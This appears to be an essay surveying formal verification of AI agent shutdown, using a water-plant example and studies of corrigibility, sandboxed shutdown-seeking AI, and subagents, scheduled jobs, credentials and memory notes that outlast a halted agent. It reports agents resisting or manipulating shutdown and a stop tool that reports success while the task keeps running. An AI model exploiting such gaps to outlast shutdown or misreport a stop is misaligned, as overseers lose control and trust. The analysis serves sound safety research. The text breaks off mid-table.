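# Environment models in shutdown proofs and what they leave out

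## What a shutdown proof says about the program and about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property. The proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, not just the cases somebody thought to test. Engineers therefore use formal verification for microchips, operating systems and control software, where one missed case can be expensive or fatal.

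People would like to prove that an AI agent, a program that pursues a task by taking actions on its own, shuts down when told to. Such a proof normally shows that the agent's own program halts within a limited time after receiving a stop signal (an instruction or switch). Halting here means only that the program stops taking steps. The agent's earlier actions can go on changing the world for minutes or years after it halts, and these later changes are its post-halt effects.

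Suppose an agent runs a small water plant. It opens and closes valves, pays suppliers and starts other programs to help with parts of the work. Its engineers have correctly proved that it halts within one second of the stop signal. An operator presses the stop switch, and the agent halts in time. At that moment, an open valve is feeding 2 litres a minute into a tank with 30 litres of free space, a payment the agent scheduled has yet to go out, and a helper program it started is still running. Fifteen minutes later the tank overflows, but none of this contradicts the theorem.

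### The three inputs of a proof

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and a property, Φ. The procedure outputs yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no otherwise. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. Some tools also provide a proof with a yes.

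In the water-plant theorem, S is the agent's program and Φ is the statement that the program takes no step later than one second after the stop signal. E needs to include only a computer that executes the program and a stop signal that may arrive at any moment. It can leave out the water, so the verifier would return yes whether the plant had ten tanks or none.

Engineers rarely know exactly how an environment will behave, so they often describe it with nondeterminism, which means they list the behaviours that might occur, without probabilities, and require the proof to hold for all of them. Seshia and colleagues call such a model "over-approximate" when it may include more behaviours than are really possible. This is cautious because if nobody is sure of the flow through the valve, the model can allow any rate from 0 to 5 litres a minute, and a proof for all those rates covers the true rate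 of 2. But the proof covers uncertainty only in quantities that the model contains, so allowing a wider range of flow rates doesn't account for a payment that the model has no variable for.

This gap is hard to close for AI systems. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. A cautious model, which allows everything other drivers might do, is also likely to produce so many spurious failures that the verification becomes useless. They suggest identifying the assumptions the system depends on and monitoring those while it runs.

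The choice of E matters more now that proofs are taking less effort to produce. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, recall that the seL4 operating-system kernel took roughly twenty person-years to verify. In OSS-Verify, a project by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, an AI agent wrote machine-checked proofs for 239 entry points across 123 open-source software libraries. Each proof showed that an existing test program, which calls the library in a fixed way, never crashes. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove things to what to prove, and they give an example of a proof that succeeds on faulty code. A library hands out stored data in chunks. The test program opens the data, reads one chunk and closes it, and a verifier can show that this never crashes for any input up to 64 megabytes. But a customer's program that reads two chunks,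 as the library's rules permit, can make the library read past the end of the data. The proof misses this fault because it represents all the library's users by a test program that reads only once.

### From a fact about the machine to a fact about the world

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a precise account of what joins the two kinds of fact. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate a requirement from a specification. A requirement is a statement about the world that the customer wants to come true. A specification describes the machine's behaviour at its interface with the world. It may mention only events that the machine and the world share, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it may not depend on the future. What connects them is a set of environment properties,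 facts that hold whatever the machine does:

environment properties, specification ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows from those on the left by logic alone. Zave later summed up the attitude behind this work by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer requires that entries never outnumber payments. The controlling software receives no signal when a visitor enters, and it cannot make anyone insert a coin. It can only lock and unlock the barrier, so the argument has to rely on facts about the turnstile. Visitors cannot push a locked barrier, and pushes and entries alternate. Hydraulic damping keeps at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. Two pushes are therefore at least 760 milliseconds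 apart, and the specification requires the software to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds once the visitors have used up their coins.

That figure comes entirely from the hydraulics, although it looks like a fact about the software. Suppose the damping wore out, so that a second visitor could push after 400 milliseconds. Software that locked the barrier after 700 milliseconds would still meet its specification, and the proof would still be valid, but visitors would get in free.

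The turnstile also shows that halting has consequences of its own. Jackson and Zave point out that once a visitor has pushed the barrier, the entry can no longer be stopped, so a halt at that instant comes too late to affect it. Only the machine can issue the locking signal. If its program halts while the barrier is unlocked, however promptly, the machine violates its specification. The barrier stays unlocked, and the requirement fails when the next visitor enters without paying.

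A correct derivation can rest on a wrong environment property for a long time before anyone notices. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes a car whose handbrake should release when the driver wants to set off. The controller releases it when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, and the brake releases. Van Lamsweerde also writes that a serious incident when an Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw might have resulted from the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. That assumption fails when a plane is aquaplaning, because it moves without its wheels turning.

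Sometimes the people who did a proof know that one of its assumptions is false and say so publicly. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs of the seL4 kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model captures every channel through which information could escape. The developers know that it does not. The proof remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing channels.

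The water plant fits the same form. Its requirement is that the tank does not overflow after the stop signal, and its specification is that the agent stops sending commands within one second. An environment property that could connect them is that the valve springs shut when commands cease. If the valve takes five seconds to close, about 0.2 litres enter the tank after the signal, and the requirement follows easily. But suppose the plant's valve stays where the last command left it. The entailment is still valid, but it gives no reason to believe that the tank is safe. The tank might still not overflow, for example because an operator happens to come by and close the valve.

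### What the robot believes and what is so

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) draw this boundary explicitly for autonomous machines in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. In one example, a robot searches a grid of squares for a person buried in rubble. Its program stores "beliefs", such as "there is a human here" or "this square is empty", and uses them to choose its next move. Dennis and colleagues verify only the decision-making program. They check that the agent never believes that something bad happens, instead of checking that nothing bad ever happens.

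The proof uses a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. Each time the robot's program asks for sensor data, the checker tries both answers, human seen and no human seen, without representing where the human really is. On a three-by-three grid, this was enough to prove that if the robot never believes it sees the human, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. The result holds however badly the sensors work, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will find anybody.

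The robot's belief that it has found the human shows that it has found the human only if we assume that its sensors are accurate, meaning that the robot believes it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square. To prove that the search will eventually succeed, Dennis and colleagues also assume that the robot believes it has reached a square if and only if it is there, and that the human does not move. With these three assumptions, an automatic prover derived the result. Without the last one the proof fails, because the robot and the human might never be in the same square at the same time. Checking the program alone gives guarantees that are, in the paper's words, "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

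The same limit applies to a more careful water-plant agent. Suppose its engineers add a shutdown routine that signals the valve to close, waits for confirmation and then halts. They can prove that the agent halts only after recording the valve as closed, but the valve is actually closed only if the sensor's confirmation was correct.

Dennis and colleagues then add a second robot that lifts rubble. They prove separately that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found the human, and that the lifter, once it has received such a message, will come to believe that the human is free. They join the two results by assuming that messages always arrive. The lifter's theorem doesn't require the searcher to be still running, so if the searcher is stopped just after its message arrives, the lifter still sets to work. This is welcome in a rescue, but the water plant's helper process would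 also keep running after the agent that started it halted, and it may be doing something that the operator wanted to stop.

### Three claims about a stopped agent

Someone who calls an agent's shutdown "verified" could be making any of three claims, each of which needs a larger environment model than the one before.

| Claim | What the environment model must describe | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
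| The program halts within k steps of the stop signal | The computer that runs the program, and the arrival of the signal | True |
| The agent and everything it started stop acting | Also every subagent (another agent or process that the agent started or gave work to) and every outside service that holds its instructions | False: the helper is running and the payment is pending |
| The post-halt effects stay within a stated bound | Also the equipment, the people who might intervene, and the length of time that counts | False after 15 minutes, if the bound rules out an overflow |

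Even the claim in the top row depends on the world once it is stated in seconds. A program that halts within ten million steps halts within one second on a computer that runs ten million of its steps a second. If other work slows the program to a tenth of that speed, it can take up to ten seconds, though the theorem about steps is still true. The claim also depends on the hardware. seL4's proof assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with and stays within its operating conditions.

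A proof of the claim about everything the agent started can cover only the helpers that the model includes or allows for. The claim also depends on what counts as acting. The bank will carry out the scheduled payment on its own computers, with no further step by the agent or its helper. An engineer who counts only running processes could therefore stop both programs and declare the claim satisfied, and the payment would still go through.

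Whether the claim about effects holds depends on the horizon, the length of time the guarantee covers. If nobody intervenes, the free space in the tank t minutes after the halt is 30 − 2t litres. The claim "no overflow" is true over ten minutes, with 10 litres to spare, but false over an hour, when 120 litres flow in and 90 spill onto the floor. The agent and its halt are identical in both cases. Assuming that an operator always closes the valve within ten minutes would make the one-hour claim provable, but the proof would then depend on what a person will do. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, call an environment model of this scope a world model.

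Only some of these claims imply others. If the agent and everything it started stop within one second, then the agent itself stops within one second. But claims about processes and claims about effects need separate proofs, because neither implies the other. An engineer could stop every process at the plant and the water would still run. A helper that only added a line to a log file once a day could run for years without breaking any reasonable bound on effects.

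A shutdown argument can depend heavily on assumptions about people. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses an AI whose goal is to be shut down, kept in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with the shutdown button outside it. An AI strong enough to break out would press the button, which would warn its developers. The paper sketches an informal theorem that developers using this setup will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The proof assumes that any dangerous AI could escape the sandbox, that capabilities grow without large jumps, and that an AI that can escape will do so and press the button at once. The final assumption is that people immediately stop building stronger systems when that happens, though the paper acknowledges that they might continue. If they do, the AI will still have shut down as predicted, but the developers can go on to build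 the dangerous system that the theorem was supposed to rule out.

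## How formal models represent shutdown

To prove a theorem about shutdown, researchers first have to choose a mathematical object to represent it. Some use a counter that runs out, and others use a state that the system never leaves, a set of states labelled safe, or a variable in a causal diagram. Each choice involves an assumption about what happens in the world after the agent halts. If the agent runs a water plant, for example, that assumption determines whether the model can represent a flooded floor.

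### Halting by construction

The approach that needs the smallest environment model builds the halt into the program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that no program can take an arbitrary AI system and always decide correctly whether its outputs will satisfy a "judge" function, which classifies each output as acceptable or unacceptable. If such a verifier existed, we could take any program and build an AI that runs it and then, only if it finishes, gives an unacceptable output. Checking the AI with the verifier would show whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this.

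This result is about arbitrary systems, which engineers don't have to build. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations, so every pass through it ends. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and might never produce the token that marks the end, so developers cap the number of tokens. But Melo and colleagues point out that an agent is often a loop that calls the language model repeatedly, and the loop can run forever even though every call ends. They propose putting a counter on the whole agent, or building in a parameter that replaces its output with a fixed final value after a set number of iterations. They also allow a small set of final states, perhaps 32, as long as the system can't leave the set and human specialists can examine each state.

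A halting proof for such an agent needs almost no environment model. If the counter starts at 10,000 and every iteration ends, the agent halts after at most 10,000 iterations, whatever the water is doing. The proof assumes that nothing resets the counter and nothing outside restarts the agent. A scheduling program that restarts the agent whenever it stops would break this assumption by putting the counter inside another loop. The counter alone also doesn't make the agent respond to the stop signal, so the engineers would have to add a check for the signal at every iteration.

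Many models represent a halted agent by a null action, a fixed "do nothing" input that the rest of the model receives from then on. The effect of that input depends on the plant. One valve might treat a final value of 0 as "close" and another as "no new command", but the halting proof is the same for both.

### A state that the system never leaves

To study whether an agent would resist shutdown, researchers need a model that lets them compare shutdown with the agent's other options. They often use a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, and rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Shutdown is usually an absorbing state, meaning one that the system never leaves.

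*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses such a state to study corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes their conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down as it creates new subsystems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too. Nayebi's paraphrase adds that the agent shouldn't try to get itself shut down and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

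In Nayebi's opening model, the agent cannot observe the state directly. An action called OFF always leads to a null state, where the reward is zero forever. Another action, REWIRE, replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. The model also includes catastrophic states, which people consider bad but which earn the agent positive reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward function, maximised as a discounted sum, meets all the corrigibility conditions across such environments. In the shutdown part of the proof, OFF is worth 0, so an agent that expects carrying on to be worth more than 0 won't choose it. For example, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, carrying on forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

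The null state also builds in the assumption that the plant ends up in the same state whether the valve was open or closed. This does not affect Nayebi's theorem, which is about what the agent chooses while it is still running, but it would mislead an engineer who used the model to design a shutdown routine. In the model, the agent earns nothing after the halt for having closed the valve beforehand. If it expects a spill that would reduce its reward by 100 units, it can avoid the penalty by choosing OFF, even though the water would keep running in a real plant.

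Some designs make the absorbing state the agent's goal. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe an agent from Martin and colleagues whose rewards are negative everywhere except at shutdown, where the reward is zero. The agent therefore shuts down as soon as it can. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* warns that an AI with this kind of goal might first start other powerful AI systems to ensure its shutdown succeeds, or rearrange the world so that its plan can't fail. The paper therefore calls for shutdown that is graceful as well as quick. Discounting can favour a quick shutdown, but a reward for reaching the absorbing state can't favour a graceful one, because every way of halting ends in the same state.

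### Nayebi's theorems

Nayebi's positive results use a one-round game between an assistant and a human. The assistant can disable the off switch and act, propose an action and wait, or turn itself off. If it waits, the human replies ON or OFF. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five scores:

- deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for either other move;
- switch access, which falls if the assistant changes the expected working of the switch;
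- truthfulness, which is +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise;
- a penalty for its impact on the world;
- ordinary task utility, which lies between −B and B.

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, and the main condition on them is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅. Theorem 1 states that every optimal policy then waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum, and pursues the task only within those limits. Nayebi proves that it waits by moving probability from acting or switching off to waiting. Each unit of probability moved gains at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, which the condition makes positive. Unsurprisingly, an agent waits when waiting earns its most heavily weighted reward, but the theorem establishes how heavy that weight has to be.

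Theorem 2 allows for errors in learning the scores and in planning, and shows that the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to these errors. Theorem 3 extends this to many rounds and to agents that start subagents, which inherit the same scores. If there are no errors, there are no failures. Otherwise the bound multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 0.05, this factor is 168,421 after five rounds.

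The theorem's conditions force γ to be low, although such a low value looks like an unfair choice. They require a safety margin, which is at most α₄, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with α₅ multiplied by B). Since α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, that sum is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi puts the limit as high as 1/3 and suggests capping the rewards for higher γ, but that estimate doesn't fully account for the ordering of the weights.

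Theorem 3 also compares the agent with an immediate shutdown, and this comparison depends on how the model treats the world. The value of immediate shutdown is the utility of being off in the initial state, repeated in every round. A plant that was about to flood when the agent was switched off would therefore be valued forever as if its floor were still dry. The guarantee of net benefit is very weak anyway, because it requires even the worst safe round to be worth at least B, the most any round can be worth, and in that case it tolerates no error.

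Nayebi considers what anyone could verify after an attacker has modified the agent, and proves that no program can decide, for every pair of agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The argument resembles the one by Melo and colleagues: for any program, we can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves only if the program finishes. The environment in this proof is a trivial placeholder, so a better environment model wouldn't remove the difficulty.

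The problem becomes manageable if the verifier checks only a fixed number of steps, H, because it can then simulate the agent in the encoded environment many times and estimate how often a violation occurs. Nayebi shows that this takes a reasonable amount of computing time and can keep the agent's internals private. But in the proof from July 2025, the procedure returns "SAFE" if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter, while the definition of safety requires a probability of zero. An agent that commits a violation in one run out of ten would usually pass. The corrigibility conditions also apply only to rounds before shutdown, so a flood after the halt wouldn't count as a violation, even if the environment included the tank and H were very large.

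### A switch that couldn't fail

One definition in the July 2025 version makes the off switch count as functional in every state, so it can't test whether the switch works. Nayebi defined the shutdown set as all the states that result from the assistant's OFF move or the human's OFF reply. Write f(S, wait, OFF) for the state that results when the assistant waits in state S and the human replies OFF. The switch counts as functional in S if f(S, wait, OFF) is in the shutdown set. This is always true, because the set includes every state that results from the human's OFF reply.

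Suppose somebody has cut the wire to the switch, so the agent keeps running when the human presses it. The resulting state still belongs to the "shutdown set" because it follows from pressing the switch, so the switch counts as functional. The score for switch access is then 0 whatever the agent does. Theorem 1 still holds, because its proof needs only that waiting scores 0 here and that nothing scores higher, but its guarantee about switch access is vacuous. The deference score still discourages the move that disables the switch.

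Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and the workshop version published in February 2026 corrects the definition. Nayebi now splits the state into an environment part and a flag that records whether the agent is ON or OFF. The shutdown set contains the states whose flag is OFF, so a cut wire leads to a state outside the set. Once the flag is OFF, it stays OFF, while the environment keeps changing. The baseline of doing nothing used to leave the world exactly as it was, so an open valve added no water to the tank, but now the environment continues for one step without the agent.

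The multi-round part of the paper lacks this repair. OFF still leads to an absorbing state there, and Nayebi specifies that this covers the whole hidden state, including the list of active subagents. At the plant, the tank would have 30 litres of free space forever, and the helper program would stay on the list without ever doing anything. The obvious remedy is to let the environment and the subagents keep changing after OFF, and to evaluate the utility of each new state. The bound on misbehaviour before the halt would probably still hold, since its proof relies mainly on bounded rewards. The comparison with immediate shutdown would then depend on how well the model predicts the plant.

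### States that the modeller labels safe

Gunter and colleagues replace the single absorbing state with a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it enters. The modeller chooses the set, which might contain the states where the agent has switched itself off or handed control to humans for the rest of the run. The modeller can also require that the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment, that it create no remote subagents, or that the shutdown be harmless. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that subagent creation may be hard to quantify in practice.

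"Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents" examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible reward reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that it doesn't "play dead". The paper measures similarity by comparing the environments' behaviour and rewards. For systems such as language models, which follow a fixed policy, it bounds how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as the inputs change.

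An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, so the theorem has to exclude it. If the plant's agent is off but has a 1-in-1,000 chance per minute of restarting, it will stay off for almost 17 hours on average. The smaller the chance, the more the state resembles a real shutdown, but the agent will eventually restart if the chance is above zero.

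The requirement that the agent can't escape the safe set can expose an inadequate definition of safety, as long as the model includes the water. Suppose the engineers label a state safe if the agent is off and the floor is dry. The plant meets this description when the agent halts, but fifteen minutes later the floor is wet and the plant has left the safe set. The label fails the requirement, so the engineers need a better one, perhaps "the agent and its helper are off and the valve is closed", which works if nobody else opens the valve. But if the model leaves out the water, the label "the agent is off" meets the requirement.

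This approach doesn't test whether the agent obeys a stop signal. As Gunter and colleagues point out, an agent can resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, and still meet their definition if it shuts down later.

### Separating obedience from shutdown

Carey and Everitt put more of the surroundings into the model. Their example is a chatbot that its developers trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after being told to stop. Their model represents these possibilities with five variables, which influence one another along this path:

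D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before any request. H is the human's request, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. D₂ is the agent's decision whether to obey. S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents really have shut down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

Because D₂ and S are separate, the model can describe an agent that decides to obey but still fails to shut down, for example because the agent created subagents at D₁ that ignore the request. When the plant's agent halts but its helper keeps running, D₂ is a decision to obey but S is not 0. The diagram does not show how helpers come to outlast the agent in practice. The model can also describe a human who pulls the plug, so that the request brings about shutdown whatever the agent decides.

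Carey and Everitt then define three conditions, in which U with S = 0 means the utility that would result if everything shut down:

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The notation do(H = 0) means that the request to shut down is imposed from outside, whatever the human would otherwise have said.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, E[U] < E[U with S = 0].
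- *Caution*: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0, so shutting the agent down has non-negative expected value for the human.

"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" calls a policy *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, is cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. It calls a policy *beneficial* if expected utility is nonnegative (E[U] ≥ 0), and proves that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial.

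The proof divides the situations that the human might observe into two groups. Let A contain the situations in which letting the agent continue is worse, in expectation, than shutting it down. In A, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent carries it out, so U equals U with S = 0. Outside A, the expected value of U is at least that of U with S = 0, by the definition of A. Averaging over all the situations, each weighted by its probability, gives

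E[U] ≥ E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution.

Carey and Everitt added caution to close a loophole. An agent could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster, and then even a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it. Numbers that Nayebi uses for another purpose illustrate what goes wrong without caution. If acting is worth −2 to the human and shutdown is worth −1, a vigilant human will always stop an obedient agent but will still end up with −1.

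Nayebi borrows the three conditions but applies caution to the initial state, before the agent acts. This makes little difference in a one-round game, where the agent has had no earlier chance to act. The many-round theorem keeps the same assumption, so it requires switching off to be harmless when the plant has just started, but not after the agent has opened the valve. Carey and Everitt instead calculate caution under the agent's actual policy, which includes opening the valve in D₁.

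Caution is also the condition most relevant to post-halt effects. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to *non-obstruction*. Roughly, this means that the human does at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down, even if the human's values change, as long as the human stays vigilant. An agent whose shutdown would flood the plant can easily pass this test, because it is being compared with a flood, and almost any other outcome is better.

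### The same policy with and without the tank

Suppose the agent opens the valve in the morning and plans to close it just before the tank is full. To the plant's owner, the water delivered before a stop is worth 5, letting the agent finish the job is worth 10, and a spill is worth −100. The environment model determines whether this policy counts as cautious.

| What the environment model includes | E[U with S = 0] | Cautious? |
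|---|---|---|
| The agent, its helper and the delivered water, but no tank | 5 | Yes |
| Also the tank, over the 10 minutes after the halt | 5 | Yes |
| The tank over an hour, and nobody intervenes | 5 − 100 = −95 | No |
| The tank over an hour, and an operator closes the valve in time with probability 0.9 | 5 − 10 = −5 | No |
| The same, with probability 0.97 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Yes |

The agent's program is the same in every row. If the model includes an operator who closes the valve in time with probability q, the policy is cautious when 5 − 100(1 − q) ≥ 0, that is, when q is at least 0.95.

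In the model without the tank, the policy can meet all three conditions, and the theorem then correctly implies that the policy is beneficial according to that model's U. At the real plant, the agent has made shutdown harmful just by opening a valve, and an operator who presses the stop switch ends up with −95. An operator who knew about the tank would compare 10 for continuing with −95 for stopping, so vigilance wouldn't require a stop.

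The variable S covers the helper but not the scheduled payment, so caution covers the payment only if the modeller includes it in U. Caution also assumes that shutdown stops everything S covers. If the helper can't be stopped, obedience fails rather than caution.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less use for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest that penalties on large or irreversible effects might approximate caution without the true utility function. Such penalties would still need a causal model of what the agent's actions do.

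### Shutdown relative to circumstances

Carey and Everitt also observe that switching off a system directly may be dangerous if it runs something like an electricity network. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. This is hard to specify with one instruction for every situation.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) offers a formulation that allows for this difference. It starts from a version by Elliott Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In related work, Thornley treats a trajectory as roughly the "life" of an agent and compares short lives with long ones. If a trajectory ends when the agent halts, it doesn't include later events, such as a flood.

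Thorstad asks instead for an agent that shuts down on request in specified circumstances C, doesn't try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The definition includes C because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. Thorstad also drops the rule against causing shutdown requests, because it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad is interested in arguments that AI threatens human survival, so the paper concentrates on circumstances in which the agent's actions would cause an existential catastrophe. A proof that an agent shuts down in other circumstances wouldn't establish whether it shuts down in these.

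For the water plant, the engineers could write one rule for when the valve is closed (halt within one second) and another for when it is open (close the valve, then halt within ten seconds). The second rule gives the agent more time to act after the stop signal, which is a bad idea if the operator pressed the switch because the agent was mishandling the valves. The engineers might then prefer a separate device to close the valve. Using two rules also requires the agent to know whether the valve is open, which again depends on the valve's sensor.

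## Subagents, scheduled jobs and credentials that outlast the agent

A model of the agent's program alone can't represent the difference between a quiet plant and one where the helper is still working and the bank is about to pay a supplier. It also needs variables for what the agent left behind in other programs, on other computers and in files. Carey and Everitt's variable S, which requires subagents to have shut down too, covers only some of this.

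### Child processes and subagents

To represent the helper, an environment model needs a variable for the set of running processes. A process is one running copy of a program, and a process that starts another becomes its parent. On common operating systems, ending the parent doesn't automatically end the child. In POSIX, the standard behind Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems, the page *_Exit(3p)* specifies that the end of a process "does not directly terminate its children". On Linux, according to Linux man-pages' *_exit.2* (2025), the children pass to init, the first process that the system starts, or to a nearer process that has registered to adopt them. The plant's helper therefore gets a new parent and keeps running.

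Under POSIX, an agent's exit can still end other programs indirectly. For example, if the agent controls a terminal session, the system responds to its exit by sending a hang-up signal to the programs in the foreground of that session, which ends them unless they ignore or handle it. But a background service usually has no terminal, so the plant's engineers shouldn't rely on this. In *Quine*, Ke (2026) builds agents directly out of Unix processes and lists child processes among the resources that exit "releases" if the parent doesn't wait for them. This agrees with POSIX only if "releases" means letting go of the children rather than ending them.

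Some subagents don't depend on the program that the user closes. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background service owns the sessions of the main agent and its subagents, so all of them keep running when the user disconnects. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) presents a formal model in which every subagent has either a one-time or a persistent lifespan. A persistent subagent carries out long-running duties and may be on a different computer from its parent. An environment model that lists only the processes on the plant's own machine would miss a subagent on another computer.

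### Jobs that wait for a time or an event

A scheduled job can survive even when none of the agent's processes are running. Suppose the agent has told the plant's computer to flush a filter every night at 2 a.m. The job is a line in a timetable that a system program reads and acts on. An engineer who checked the running processes in the evening would find nothing that belonged to the agent, but at 2 a.m. a new process would start and flush the filter. The variable missing from the environment model is the set of pending triggers, each with a condition and an action.

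The condition can also be an event. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that can sleep until a file changes or a group of subagents finishes. A worker agent in this system sleeps after completing its task, and any incoming message wakes it. It may look halted while it sleeps, but its state isn't absorbing, because a message can end it.

### Messages and transactions already sent

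Suppose the agent told the bank at 9 a.m. to pay a supplier €800 at 6 p.m., and an operator stops the agent at 5.30 p.m. The bank will still pay, so the model needs a variable for accepted but unfinished requests and for messages still in transit.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent's work can continue even though every local check suggests it has stopped. The agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The agent's controller then receives a successful response to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's access token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and act on the reservation.

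An agent can also send messages while a person is deciding whether to allow them. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) ran four language models in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. One branch of the workflow was paused for human approval, and a parallel branch contained a sensitive action. In 215 of 1,200 runs the action went ahead during the pause, so a later refusal couldn't prevent it. Khan chose three tasks that tend to produce this pattern, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

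### Credentials that remain valid

A credential, such as a password or access token, lets whoever holds it make requests that a service will accept. It usually stays valid after the process that obtained it exits, and a subagent may hold a copy. The environment model therefore needs to record which credentials are valid, who holds them and when they expire.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that starts 50 subagents, each with a token that lasts an hour. The operator shuts the agent down when it begins to produce insecure code, but the subagents can keep changing and deploying software until their tokens expire. Deochake calls a subagent that can still authenticate after its parent's revocation a "zombie". The zombie window is the longest time a subagent can remain in this state.

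These subagents may have as much authority as the agent that started them. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. With similar defaults at the plant, a subagent started to read a water meter could also open every valve.

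### Notes that another agent will read

An agent can influence later agents through saved memory even when nothing is running and all its credentials have expired. The environment models leave out the contents of any file that another agent will later treat as information or instructions. Li and colleagues found that text an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session in all three products. Deleting the file didn't remove the note, because the session transcript still contained a copy.

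Suppose the plant's agent writes "open the inlet valve fully at dawn" in its notes and then halts. The next day the engineers start a new agent, which reads the note and opens the valve using its own valid credentials. This would happen even if the engineers had killed every old process, deleted every scheduled job and revoked every old token.

A single "memory" variable may be too coarse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the context of a conversation, memories of past episodes, the record of a task that can resume, learned skills and lasting authority. A resumable task could restart a pump, whereas a memory of having run the pump might do nothing. In Cai and Zhang's model, a subagent can inherit all, some or none of its parent's memory. If it receives a copy when it starts, that copy won't include a note the parent adds later, such as "the operator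 wants everything stopped".

### How agent systems stop their own work

Li and colleagues also tested whether the three coding agents could stop background tasks. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running with init as its new parent. The task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the process, not the process. This happened in all five runs, which are too few to measure precisely how common the failure is. A proof that concluded "the task list is empty" would hold for this software even while the task was still running.

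The table combines these results with the controls that *Airlock* (2026) lists for two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, and for A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks.

| System | What its stop control does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reports success and removes the task from the list | The task's process |
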